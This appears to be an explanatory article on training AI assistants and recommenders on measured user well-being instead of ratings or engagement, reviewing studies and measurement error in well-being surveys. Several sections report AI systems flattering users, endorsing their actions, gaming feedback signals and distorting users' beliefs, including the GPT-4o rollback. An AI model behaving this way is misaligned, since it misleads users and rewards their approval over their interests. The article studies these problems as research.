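# Training AI systems on measured user well-being instead of expressed preferences

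## What would it mean to train an AI system on well-being?

Developers train most chatbots and most recommender systems (software that selects and orders posts, videos, songs or products for each user) to give users whatever they rate highly, choose or keep using. Training on measured well-being would instead reward a system when surveys or other stated measures show that its users are doing better weeks or months later. Versions of this proposal come from research on recommender systems and, more recently, on assistants such as ChatGPT. They all start from the observation that an expressed preference, meaning what a user says or shows they want at the time, is a judgement about a reply or a video and contains no information about how the person's life went afterwards.

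### How an assistant learns from ratings

An assistant begins as a language model that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Such a model continues text and has no built-in habit of following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of requests with good answers, a step that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes as standard practice. Then comes the method that gives the book its title, RLHF for short. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, contains the classic version:

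1. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements. It takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number, a prediction of how much people would like that response.
3. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model limits how much the assistant can exploit errors in the reward model.

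In the InstructGPT set-up, each training episode ends as soon as the reward model has scored the reply, so the score does not depend on the user's next message or on what happens to the user over the following month.

The judgements usually come from paid annotators working from guidelines, but they can also come from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply, which happens to about 0.1% of messages. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Optimising too strongly for hearts also produced models that signed off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

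Large developers now mix many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. "Rating" here is shorthand for that whole mix, which is used to grade the response.

### How a recommender ranks

A recommender chooses among far more items than anyone could look through, so it works in stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining pool, sometimes billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and the user gets those with the highest scores. Many systems reorder the list at the end to vary the topics and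 sources.

The score, which encodes the system's objective, is typically a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will click, share, comment and so on, plus other signals such as the credibility of the source. Suppose a platform gives a click a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10. An article with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Another, with chances of 10% and 4%, scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so it ranks higher.

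Practitioners call this optimising for engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of user behaviours that occur during normal use of a platform and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The definition does not require the correlation to hold. Some platforms also use surveys. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and companies commonly train models to predict such answers for the great majority of users, who are never asked. The ranking then takes survey answers into account, but those answers are about individual posts rather than the user's well-being.

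### The two objectives

For an assistant, the usual objective is to find the policy with the highest value of

J₁(π) = E[ r(x, y) ]

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs, and each trained version of a model is one policy. The symbol x is a prompt together with the conversation before it, y is π's reply to x, and r(x, y) is the rating that the reward model predicts. E is the average over the training prompts and the replies that π might give. The penalty for drift adds another term. For a recommender, the ranking score replaces r.

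The proposal replaces this with

J₂(π) = E[ W(u, T) | π ]

where u is a user, T is a later date, say three months after first use, and W(u, T) is how well that user's life is going on that date. The upright bar means "given": the average runs over users, and over everything that may happen to them, given that policy π has served them in the meantime.

The two objectives also differ in what they average over and in what the measured quantity depends on. The first averages over prompts, so if the prompts come from real traffic, a person who sends two hundred messages counts two hundred times as much as a person who sends one. The second averages over people. And r depends on one prompt and one reply, whereas W depends on every reply the user received, on what the user did about them, and on work, health, family and luck. Those outside causes make the averages very noisy, but they don't favour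 one policy over another as long as the same sorts of people use both, because they add the same amount to each average.

Another problem with J₂ is that nobody can observe W. A developer can collect a survey score, S(u, T), instead, but a system that maximises E[ S(u, T) | π ] is maximising something slightly, or perhaps very, different from J₂.

### A weekly request for reassurance

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, illustrates the contrast with a user who repeatedly asks an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose the user asks once a week about a partner who answers messages late and avoids making plans. A comforting reply would be something like "They're probably just busy". A franker reply would say that late messages don't show whether the partner is interested, and would ask what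 stops the user from raising it with the partner.

Ratings probably favour comforting replies, since they relieve the worry immediately. Each of the twelve weeks is judged separately, and the comforting reply can be rated highest every time. Anderson and colleagues point out that no single one of these answers need be wrong. Over weeks, though, they can delay an honest look at the relationship, and an evaluation that grades one turn at a time never penalises that delay.

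Now suppose the reward is a life-satisfaction score from a survey in week twelve. If the franker replies led the user to talk to the partner, and the two of them sorted things out, the score might be higher, and the twelve replies would share the credit. This is a thought experiment, and other outcomes are possible. Perhaps the partner really was busy, in which case the comforting replies did no harm and spared the user some bad evenings. Perhaps the frank conversation ended the relationship in week ten. A survey in week twelve would then measure the user at a low point, while a survey a year later could favour the franker replies. The time of measurement, T, is therefore part of the objective, and whoever sets it is choosing which parts of a person's life count.

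### Four things that go under the same name

People can mean quite different things by building AI "for well-being". The table sorts these meanings by the source of the judgement and by what would happen in the reassurance case.

| Approach | Source of the judgement | In the reassurance case | Does it train the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on measured outcomes | Users' answers to an outcome survey, weeks or months later | Replies earn reward if the users who received them report better lives at three months | Yes |
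| Training on a rubric of caring behaviour | Experts who decide beforehand what a good reply contains | A reply earns reward for helping the user to tolerate the uncertainty | Yes |
| Using well-being only to evaluate | The same kind of outcome survey | The developer compares the three-month scores of two finished versions | No |
| Asking for considered preferences | Users who look back over their own use | The user reviews the twelve conversations and reports whether they were worth having | It can |

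Rubrics are the easiest measure to apply, because a grader can use them on a single reply. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether a reply helps the user tolerate ambiguity instead of resolving it too early, whether it invites the user to take another person's perspective, and whether it separates emotional support from endorsement. Psychologists link these markers to well-being, but each is still a prediction that such replies leave people better off, and someone has to check it against outcomes. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, note a related limit in Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model against written principles. It makes the model less dependent on people's preferences but still generally grades isolated outputs, so a model could score perfectly on a rubric of kindness without improving anyone's life.

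Evaluation and training are less distinct than the table makes them look. Anderson and colleagues want opt-in follow-ups to be used for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them, which seems sensible. However, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes companies that track a measure and favour product changes that improve it. A developer who builds ten versions and releases the one with the best survey score has also optimised for that score, though far more weakly than a training run would.

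Considered preferences are the easiest to mistake for well-being, because users report both later, after reflection. In the scheme that Stray, Vendrov and colleagues outline, a platform shows users a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, gives them time to think, and asks how happy they are with it or how well it matches their goals. The answer is better informed than a thumbs-up, but it is still a judgment of the product. Our user could approve of all twelve conversations and be less satisfied with life than before, or regret them all while life goes well for other reasons.

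### Two kinds of evidence about welfare

Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and what a preference or a survey answer can show about it depends partly on which theory is right. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes three families of theory. Hedonism equates well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories equate it with the fulfilment of a person's preferences. Objective list theories equate it with having certain valuable things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, regardless of how the person feels about them.

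A preference between two replies is comparative, and it depends on what the person knows at the time about where each reply will lead. A hedonist would treat it as a forecast of pleasure, which can be wrong. A desire theorist would take it more seriously, but many desire theorists count only desires about one's life as a whole, or desires one would have with full information and time to think, and a thumbs-up given in the moment expresses neither.

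A well-being report describes a person's current condition, so it requires no forecast, but it doesn't show which reply, if any, caused that condition. It is also open to different errors, because people interpret questions and scales differently, and answers from different cultures or age groups may not be comparable. A hedonist will look to reports of mood. A desire theorist might prefer reports of life satisfaction, where people judge their lives by their own standards. An objective list theorist will want facts that neither measure covers, such as whether the user still sees any friends. Gabriel and colleagues treat self-reports as proxies, because on most definitions nobody can observe well-being directly.

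A conflict between a user's ratings and the later survey therefore does not by itself prove the ratings wrong. Anderson and colleagues decline to choose among the three theories of well-being, and the outcomes they want to measure (less regret, progress toward goals, better relationships, more accurate beliefs) would not all fit easily under any one of them.

### From clickbait to assistants

The idea is older than today's chatbots. Early recommenders often ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles. Yahoo, Facebook and others responded by adding dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that such fixes can create new problems, as when moving from clicks to time in the app reduces clickbait while increasing addiction. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed several of its systems to account for "meaningful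 social interactions", which they describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. When their paper appeared, Facebook had published no data on the outcome.

A year later, Stray, Halevy and colleagues named long-term well-being as a major open problem for recommender systems. They divided the problem into defining well-being to suit the context, measuring it in a running product, and optimising for results months or years away.

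Serious discussion of this question for AI assistants began in 2024, when Gabriel and colleagues, a large group mostly at Google, devoted a chapter to well-being. They described two ways to improve it. Developers could optimise directly for well-being outcomes, or well-being could improve as a by-product of better planning and problem-solving. They firmly held that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but were agnostic about whether developers should set out to raise it.

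The issue drew public attention in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction with a product is closer to measured well-being than a thumbs-up is, but it is not the same thing. Denton and colleagues make a similar complaint about recommender systems, where "long-term value" has mostly come to mean user retention.

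Anderson and colleagues now ask providers for at least one opt-in mode built around well-being. Denton and colleagues want training methods that can tell when short-term and long-term goals agree and when they conflict. Like Anderson and colleagues, they do not want a single fixed idea of welfare to replace immediate preferences. The practical obstacle they describe is that research on the long-run effects of AI use generally appears after developers have built the model, and it rarely influences the objectives or data for the next one.

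## Do ratings and engagement show whether people end up better off?

The argument for training on well-being instead of preferences depends on the claim that the replies people approve of are often not the ones that leave them better off. To test this, researchers need people to use different versions of a system, rate them, and answer questions about their lives some weeks later. Researchers have only recently begun running such experiments on chatbots.

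Ratings can fail as a training target in two ways. Suppose users rate version A of a chatbot higher than version B. If users of both versions end up equally well off, ratings are unrelated to well-being, and training on them neither helps nor harms users. If users of A end up worse off, higher ratings go with lower well-being, and training does more harm the more it raises ratings. Most experiments so far have found no relation, and a few have found hints of a negative one.

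### How use can rise while value falls

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), built an economic model of how engagement can mislead a platform that tries to make its users as well off as possible. The platform can only observe what users do, so it treats heavy use as a sign of value.

The model represents the user's inconsistent preferences as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the next item. System 2 looks ahead and compares the whole session with other ways to spend the time. If the next item is tempting enough, System 1 keeps the user going regardless of what System 2 prefers. The user's real benefit is what System 2 gets from the session.

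A simplified example shows how engagement can rise while a user's benefit falls. Suppose a woman opens a news app every evening. On reflection, she values each of the first ten posts at 1 and later posts at nothing, because by then she has caught up. Each post also takes time that she values at 0.4. If she stops after ten, she gains 10 − 4 = 6. The platform then makes its posts more tempting, and she reads twenty before she manages to stop, which leaves her with 10 − 8 = 2. Her benefit has fallen by two thirds, but the platform measures only her use, which has doubled, so it keeps making posts more tempting. Once a typical session reaches 26 posts, she loses 0.4 each evening and deletes the app, because System 2 (her deliberate judgment) governs whether she opens it at all.

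In their full model, Kleinberg and colleagues show that users can have long sessions that give them very little, and that product changes can raise engagement steadily until people abruptly quit. They also show that a platform that maximises engagement serves its users well if the features that make a post tempting also make it worthwhile on reflection. The model shows that a platform can serve its users poorly without any bad motive, but how often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

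### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most detailed experiment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its user while changing as little else as possible. At the warm end of their scale, the chatbot jokes, displays simulated emotion, talks about itself and claims to have had experiences, while at the cold end it is formal and impersonal.

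Kirk and colleagues controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a language model's replies when added to its activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text, and they determine what it writes next. The researchers trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies they had assembled, each with one warm reply and one cold. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. In the trials, they varied the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model as Meta released it.

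The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When they simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the change in warmth in proportion to the strength of the steering, and that the replies stayed coherent.

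The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomized which of the five versions each person got, whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants.

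The table gives the average differences between the two warm versions and the two cold ones in the four-week trial. The health scores are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's scores vary.

| What participants reported | When | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | After each conversation | +7.40 points |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | After each conversation | +5.44 points |
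| How helpful it was (0–100) | After each conversation | +0.22 points, no clear difference |
| Positive mood | After each emotional conversation | +2.53 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | Weekly | +6.04 points |
| Emotional health | After four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | After four weeks | +0.04 SD, no clear difference |

The gap in engagement between the warm and cold versions shrank over time, which the averages don't show. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by session 20, because they were tiring of the warm chatbots and coming to like the cold ones more. Developers usually collect preference data from single interactions, and on these figures a first-session rating would overstate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Early ratings can therefore be a poor guide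 even to later ratings, aside from whether either reflects well-being.

Attachment moved the other way. Separation distress, Kirk and colleagues' term for the sadness at the end of each week, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the end of the study as much as a growing bond. But over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. The researchers see a split between "wanting" and "liking", a distinction from addiction research that resembles the conflict between System 1 and System 2. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The largest group, 45%,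 came to both like it and want it more.

Health did not change in line with ratings or attachment. Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being, which the researchers combined into two scores. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), so the trial would very probably have detected a change from warmth as small as a tenth of an SD. Mood did improve, but the benefit shrank from session to session.

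The trial compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. The participants were also paid volunteers with short daily sessions, and someone who talks to a companion for hours every night may respond differently. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy (unjustified agreement or praise) rose steeply as its warmth increased, so the trial can't show how much of the appeal came from friendliness and how much from agreement.

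In two comparisons from this trial, ratings of helpfulness matched health outcomes better than ratings of how engaging or likeable the chatbot was. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, and health did not differ between the two groups. They found conversations about emotional topics slightly more likeable than conversations about policy, but 4.34 points less helpful, and after a month the people assigned to emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. Two comparisons in one trial are limited evidence, and policy debates may seem more helpful simply because they contain more facts, but the results suggest that it matters which question developers ask users.

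### Advice people follow and company they enjoy

Acting on a chatbot's advice seems a more serious kind of approval than giving it a good rating. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied this in 2,302 British adults. Most of them spent twenty minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% did.

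The people who discussed a problem ended up with no better well-being than the people who talked about hobbies. Just after the conversation, they scored slightly lower, by 0.09, on a measure combining ten questionnaires. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so it had effectively disappeared.

In the advice group, people who followed the chatbot's advice improved more than people who ignored it, and rated its value about a point higher on a five-point scale. But members of the hobby group who reported following the chatbot's suggestions also improved more than the rest of their group, so the comparison within the advice group doesn't show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may both take advice and feel better for other reasons, or that some participants said what they thought the researchers wanted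 to hear. Either way, a company that compared its most responsive users with the rest would be measuring differences between the users more than the effect of its product.

One result supports using behaviour as a signal. When the chatbot had access to personal details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and people who used that version also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. However, it still did no better than a chat about hobbies.

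A trial on loneliness led by the University of British Columbia (UBC) had a similar result. It assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they did not know, chatting with a bot called Sam that was designed to be as supportive as possible, or writing a one-sentence diary entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. But only the students who texted another person had improved on a standard loneliness scale by the end, and those who chatted with Sam did no better than those who kept the diary.

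Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a reward model that scored replies for empathy would presumably have given Sam's replies higher scores. The researchers suspect that giving support, as well as receiving it, helps people feel less lonely, and students reciprocated more often when talking to a person.

After the study, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep going, followed by the chatbot group and then the diary group. Ranking the activities by continued use would therefore put the most effective one first, but it would also put the chatbot ahead of the diary, although the two had done equally little for loneliness. A company that judged its chatbot by retention would have wrongly concluded that it helped more than the diary.

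### Agreement that people like

So far, the option people like more has mostly left them no better off than the alternative. The evidence that it can leave them worse off comes largely from studies of sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. Across eleven leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

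They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who got endorsement felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

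This is strong evidence that ratings reward agreement, but weaker evidence that agreement leaves users worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after a conversation and did not track what happened to the relationship. In the live experiment, nobody could know who had been at fault, and being less willing to apologise may be an improvement for someone whose friend or partner treats them badly. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. It therefore shows that validation and disapproval had different effects, but not which of the two changed people's intentions.

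*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems by including a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, and by following people for three weeks. The 1,364 participants either talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated it more helpful and reported that they felt better and that it understood them. Over the three weeks, though, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD).

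Participants were not seeing people any less, so the change was in how those contacts felt. The researchers suggest that the chatbot raised people's standard for human contact. People felt clearly better understood by humans than by the neutral version of the AI, but that gap almost closed with the sycophantic version. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

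This result comes closest to a real reversal, in which users rated one version higher and then reported that part of their lives was going worse. Helpfulness ratings did well in the study by Kirk and colleagues, but here people also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful. Still, this is one result among several, on a measure the researchers listed in advance as exploratory. They found no effect on how well people felt understood by others or on their willingness to admit they might be wrong. Satisfaction with social contact is only one part of well-being, and someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it.

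In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice. Some users therefore notice the difference and want the franker version, but a system trained on the majority's choice would not give it to them.

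In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 1.5 million real conversations. They looked for exchanges that could disempower users by distorting their view of reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with greater potential for this kind of harm.

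Users usually gave lower ratings than normal when the conversation contained signs that they had already acted on the AI's judgement, and some of them expressed regret. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them were the exception, and they still rated the conversations favorably. That makes sense, since people who still hold a false belief don't know that anything went wrong. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would do little for them, though it would help when users come to regret something they did, such as sending a message. The study is observational, relied on an AI model to do the classifying, and didn't follow users after the chat, but it suggests that ratings are least reliable when users are least able to notice a problem.

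*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes a GPT-4o update in which OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

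No one measured well-being in this case, so it can't show that the flattering model harmed its users on average. It does show that a developer can collect favourable ratings and usage data for a model it quickly decides to withdraw. A handful of people who had been asked for their impressions warned OpenAI, but it gave the numbers more weight.

### Where ratings serve well

Nearly all of this evidence concerns personal advice and companionship, where the results of a good answer appear later, if at all. Even Anderson and colleagues, who want developers to optimise for well-being, accept that preference training works well when people can judge success immediately, and they give following instructions, explaining clearly and writing working code as examples. A programmer can run the code, and someone who has read a report can tell whether a summary covers it. A three-month survey would add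 little information about such tasks and a lot of noise.

Even for tasks like coding and summarizing, ratings are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Code that runs today may contain a security flaw that surfaces next year, and someone who reads a summary instead of the full report will not notice what the summary leaves out. A system that learns to manipulate its feedback could exploit both gaps. Better checks, such as more thorough tests or a reviewer who knows the subject, can address this without asking users how satisfied they are with their lives.

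Informed judges may also assess personal advice better than users do. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 with highly rated human replies to 50 Reddit requests for help with self-discipline. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others who give advice in their daily lives judged the replies without knowing their source. They ranked both models' replies above the best human ones, and the lead grew when they considered likely long-term benefit.

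If preference training produced pleasant but useless advice, the opposite result would be more likely. But the judges were only predicting benefits, and nobody checked whether the people who had asked became more disciplined. The judges also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. GPT-4o may give better advice, or experienced advisers may like warmth as much as everyone else does. Only measuring outcomes for the people who received the advice could show which explanation is right.

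Emotional health did not differ between users of warm and cold chatbots, so warmth did no measurable damage over a month. If people enjoy a warmer chatbot and are no worse off, that enjoyment is a reason to give it to them, and a hedonist would count the small lift in mood as well-being. Critics can reply that people could use the time better, since students in the UBC trial who spent a similar amount of time each day texting a stranger became less lonely. But according to UBC, the researchers caution that their study does not show that chatbots are harmful. They add that students have plenty of people to talk to, and that an AI companion might be more helpful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

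These results also don't show that AI cannot improve well-being. Luettgau and colleagues tested a single twenty-minute conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, a small intervention compared with everything else that happens in three weeks. Apps built to improve well-being are a different product, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health (2026)* tested one on US students for six weeks.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm to a few people that averages could hide. Depression or anxiety symptoms had meaningfully worsened by the follow-up in between 6% and 8% of participants in each group, with no clear difference between those who had discussed a problem and those who had talked about hobbies. Every group had talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how many of the people who got worse would have done so anyway.

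## How is well-being measured, and how noisy is the result?

Every well-being score varies partly by chance. Some of the people whose symptoms seemed to worsen in Luettgau and colleagues' trial may simply have answered the same questionnaire differently on another day. A developer who wants to reward an assistant for improving lives needs to know how large this chance variation is compared with the improvements.

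### What a developer could ask

The simplest instrument is a single question about life satisfaction. *Regional Cultures and the Psychological Geography of Switzerland* reports that the Swiss Household Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people, uses the version in the first row of the table below. The Satisfaction With Life Scale uses five statements. The other instruments cover shorter periods or narrower parts of life.

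| Instrument | Sample question or statement | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Single life-satisfaction question | "In general, how satisfied are you with your life?" (0–10) | Life at present |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale, 5 statements | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" (1–7) | Life as a whole, including the past |
| Repeated mood reports by phone | "How happy do you feel right now?" | The moment of answering |
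| PERMA Profiler, 23 questions | "To what extent do you lead a purposeful and meaningful life?" (0–10) | Life in general |
| Short loneliness scale, 3 questions | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" (hardly ever, some of the time, often) | No fixed period |
| Decision regret scale, 5 statements | "I would make the same choice again" (1–5) | One past decision |
| Progress towards a stated goal | "How far have you got with the goal you named in March?" | Since the user set the goal |

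PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here means absorption in what one is doing, not use of a product.

Researchers often combine instruments. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a four-week field study of a chatbot for stress, 60 adults talked to the chatbot about a recent stressor every two days. They rated their mood before and after each chat and filled in a ten-question stress scale after every fourth chat. The mood ratings can register the effect of a single chat. The standard version of the stress scale covers the past month, so answers collected about eight days apart describe mostly the same weeks.

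*Living with AI Companions* (2026) measured well-being with six questions, one each on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, and averaged the scores. An app could send a survey this short, but the average can stay level while a user becomes both happier and lonelier.

Developers would like a measure that responds quickly, because they update models often. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists the mismatch between slow changes in well-being and fast AI optimisation cycles among the main obstacles to designing AI for well-being. Mood reports fit the faster schedule, but a good mood may be gone by evening. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* asked people whether they were pleased with how the story of their life had turned out, and treated the stability of their answers as a strength. For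 a developer, that stability is a drawback, since three months with an assistant will rarely change anyone's view of their whole life.

Narrower questions are probably more sensitive to what an assistant does. The Swiss survey also collects separate 0–10 ratings of health, income, personal relationships, free time and work (*The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction*). If our user talks to an assistant only about a relationship, the relationship rating leaves out most of the effects of a pay rise or a bad back, but it also leaves out any harm the assistant does elsewhere, such as by keeping the user up at night.

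### How much of an answer is error

Psychologists treat a score as the sum of a true value and an error:

X = T + E

T is what the person would report on average if they could answer many times over without remembering or changing, and E is whatever pushed this particular answer up or down. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores (the square of the SD) that comes from real differences between people:

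reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Suppose answers to the 0–10 question have an SD of 2 points and a reliability of 0.7. That SD is realistic, since *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan* reports 2.34 for its sample. An SD of 2 gives a variance of 4, of which 30%, or 1.2, is error. The typical error of one answer is the square root of 1.2, about 1.1 points.

The change between a user's two answers includes the error from each. If those errors are independent, their variances add up to 2.4, and the typical error of the difference is about 1.55 points. Among people whose true value hasn't changed, 95% will show a difference of no more than 1.96 times that, or about 3 points, so one user's score has to rise or fall by more than 3 points to stand out from noise. A user who goes from 5 to 7 may be much better off, or the rise may come from something temporary, such as a good night's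 sleep.

Measured changes are less reliable than single answers, because most people's lives don't change much in three months. Suppose the true values at the start and the end correlate at 0.9. The variance of the true changes is then 2 × 2.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.56, against an error variance of 2.4. Only 19% of the variation in measured change would be real, even though each answer on its own had a reliability of 0.7. A training method that rewarded the replies given to each user according to that user's change would mostly be rewarding measurement error. Averaging over many users reduces the problem, but the smaller the effect the developer wants to detect, the more users are needed.

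Low scores also tend to rise without help, because an unusually low answer probably includes some random error. If the average user answers 7, a new user answers 3, and the measure has a reliability of 0.7, the best estimate of the new user's true score is 7 − 0.7 × 4 = 4.2. Their next answer will be 1.2 points higher on average even if the assistant does nothing. A product that people tend to start using when they feel bad can therefore appear to improve well-being even if it has no effect.

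Published reliability figures for single questions are close to the 0.7 in the example. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites Lucas and Donnellan, who estimated an average reliability of 0.72 from four national surveys that followed people over time. *How did the beginnings of the global COVID-19 pandemic affect mental well-being?* reports that answers to another single question, given six weeks apart, correlated at 0.67. With those values, a change would have to reach about 2.9 and 3.2 points, respectively, to stand out from noise.

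Longer scales appear much more reliable. The Satisfaction With Life Scale had a reliability of 0.90 among 5,369 Dutch adults in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*. On a scale with our SD of 2, that would cut the threshold to about 1.8 points. But the figure is Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how closely the five answers agree on a single occasion. An argument with a partner that morning could lower all five answers without lowering alpha.

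Correlations between occasions pick up these passing influences, but they also count real change as error. *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* reports an alpha of 0.88 or 0.89 for the whole scale on each of four occasions, but reliabilities of only 0.55 to 0.58 across the four occasions for the five statements taken individually. The gap is partly due to using five items instead of one, and partly due to passing influences and real change, which alpha cannot detect. The whole scale's reliability for a three-month comparison is therefore probably somewhat lower than its alpha.

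### Errors that averaging does not remove

People use rating scales differently. Someone who never gives anything a 10 will not give one to their life. To find out how common this is, *What can be learned from satisfaction assessments?* (2020) asked people for the highest and lowest ratings they would ever give in such a survey.

*The comparability of subjective scales*, a paper from the Happier Lives Institute, proposes that people who want to be understood will read a scale the way they expect others to read it, and that this makes their answers comparable. But few studies have tested comparability directly. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study of whether one person's 6 means the same as another's, Samuelsson, Dupret and Kaiser call the evidence "critically scarce".

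Randomly assigning users to versions of an assistant gives each group a similar mix of generous and grudging raters, so the groups' average ratings can still be compared. But a user whose ratings range from 1 to 10 moves the average about twice as far as one whose ratings stay between 4 and 8, even when their lives have changed equally. A system trained on the average would learn more from users with wider-ranging ratings, and would serve them better if their needs differ from other users'.

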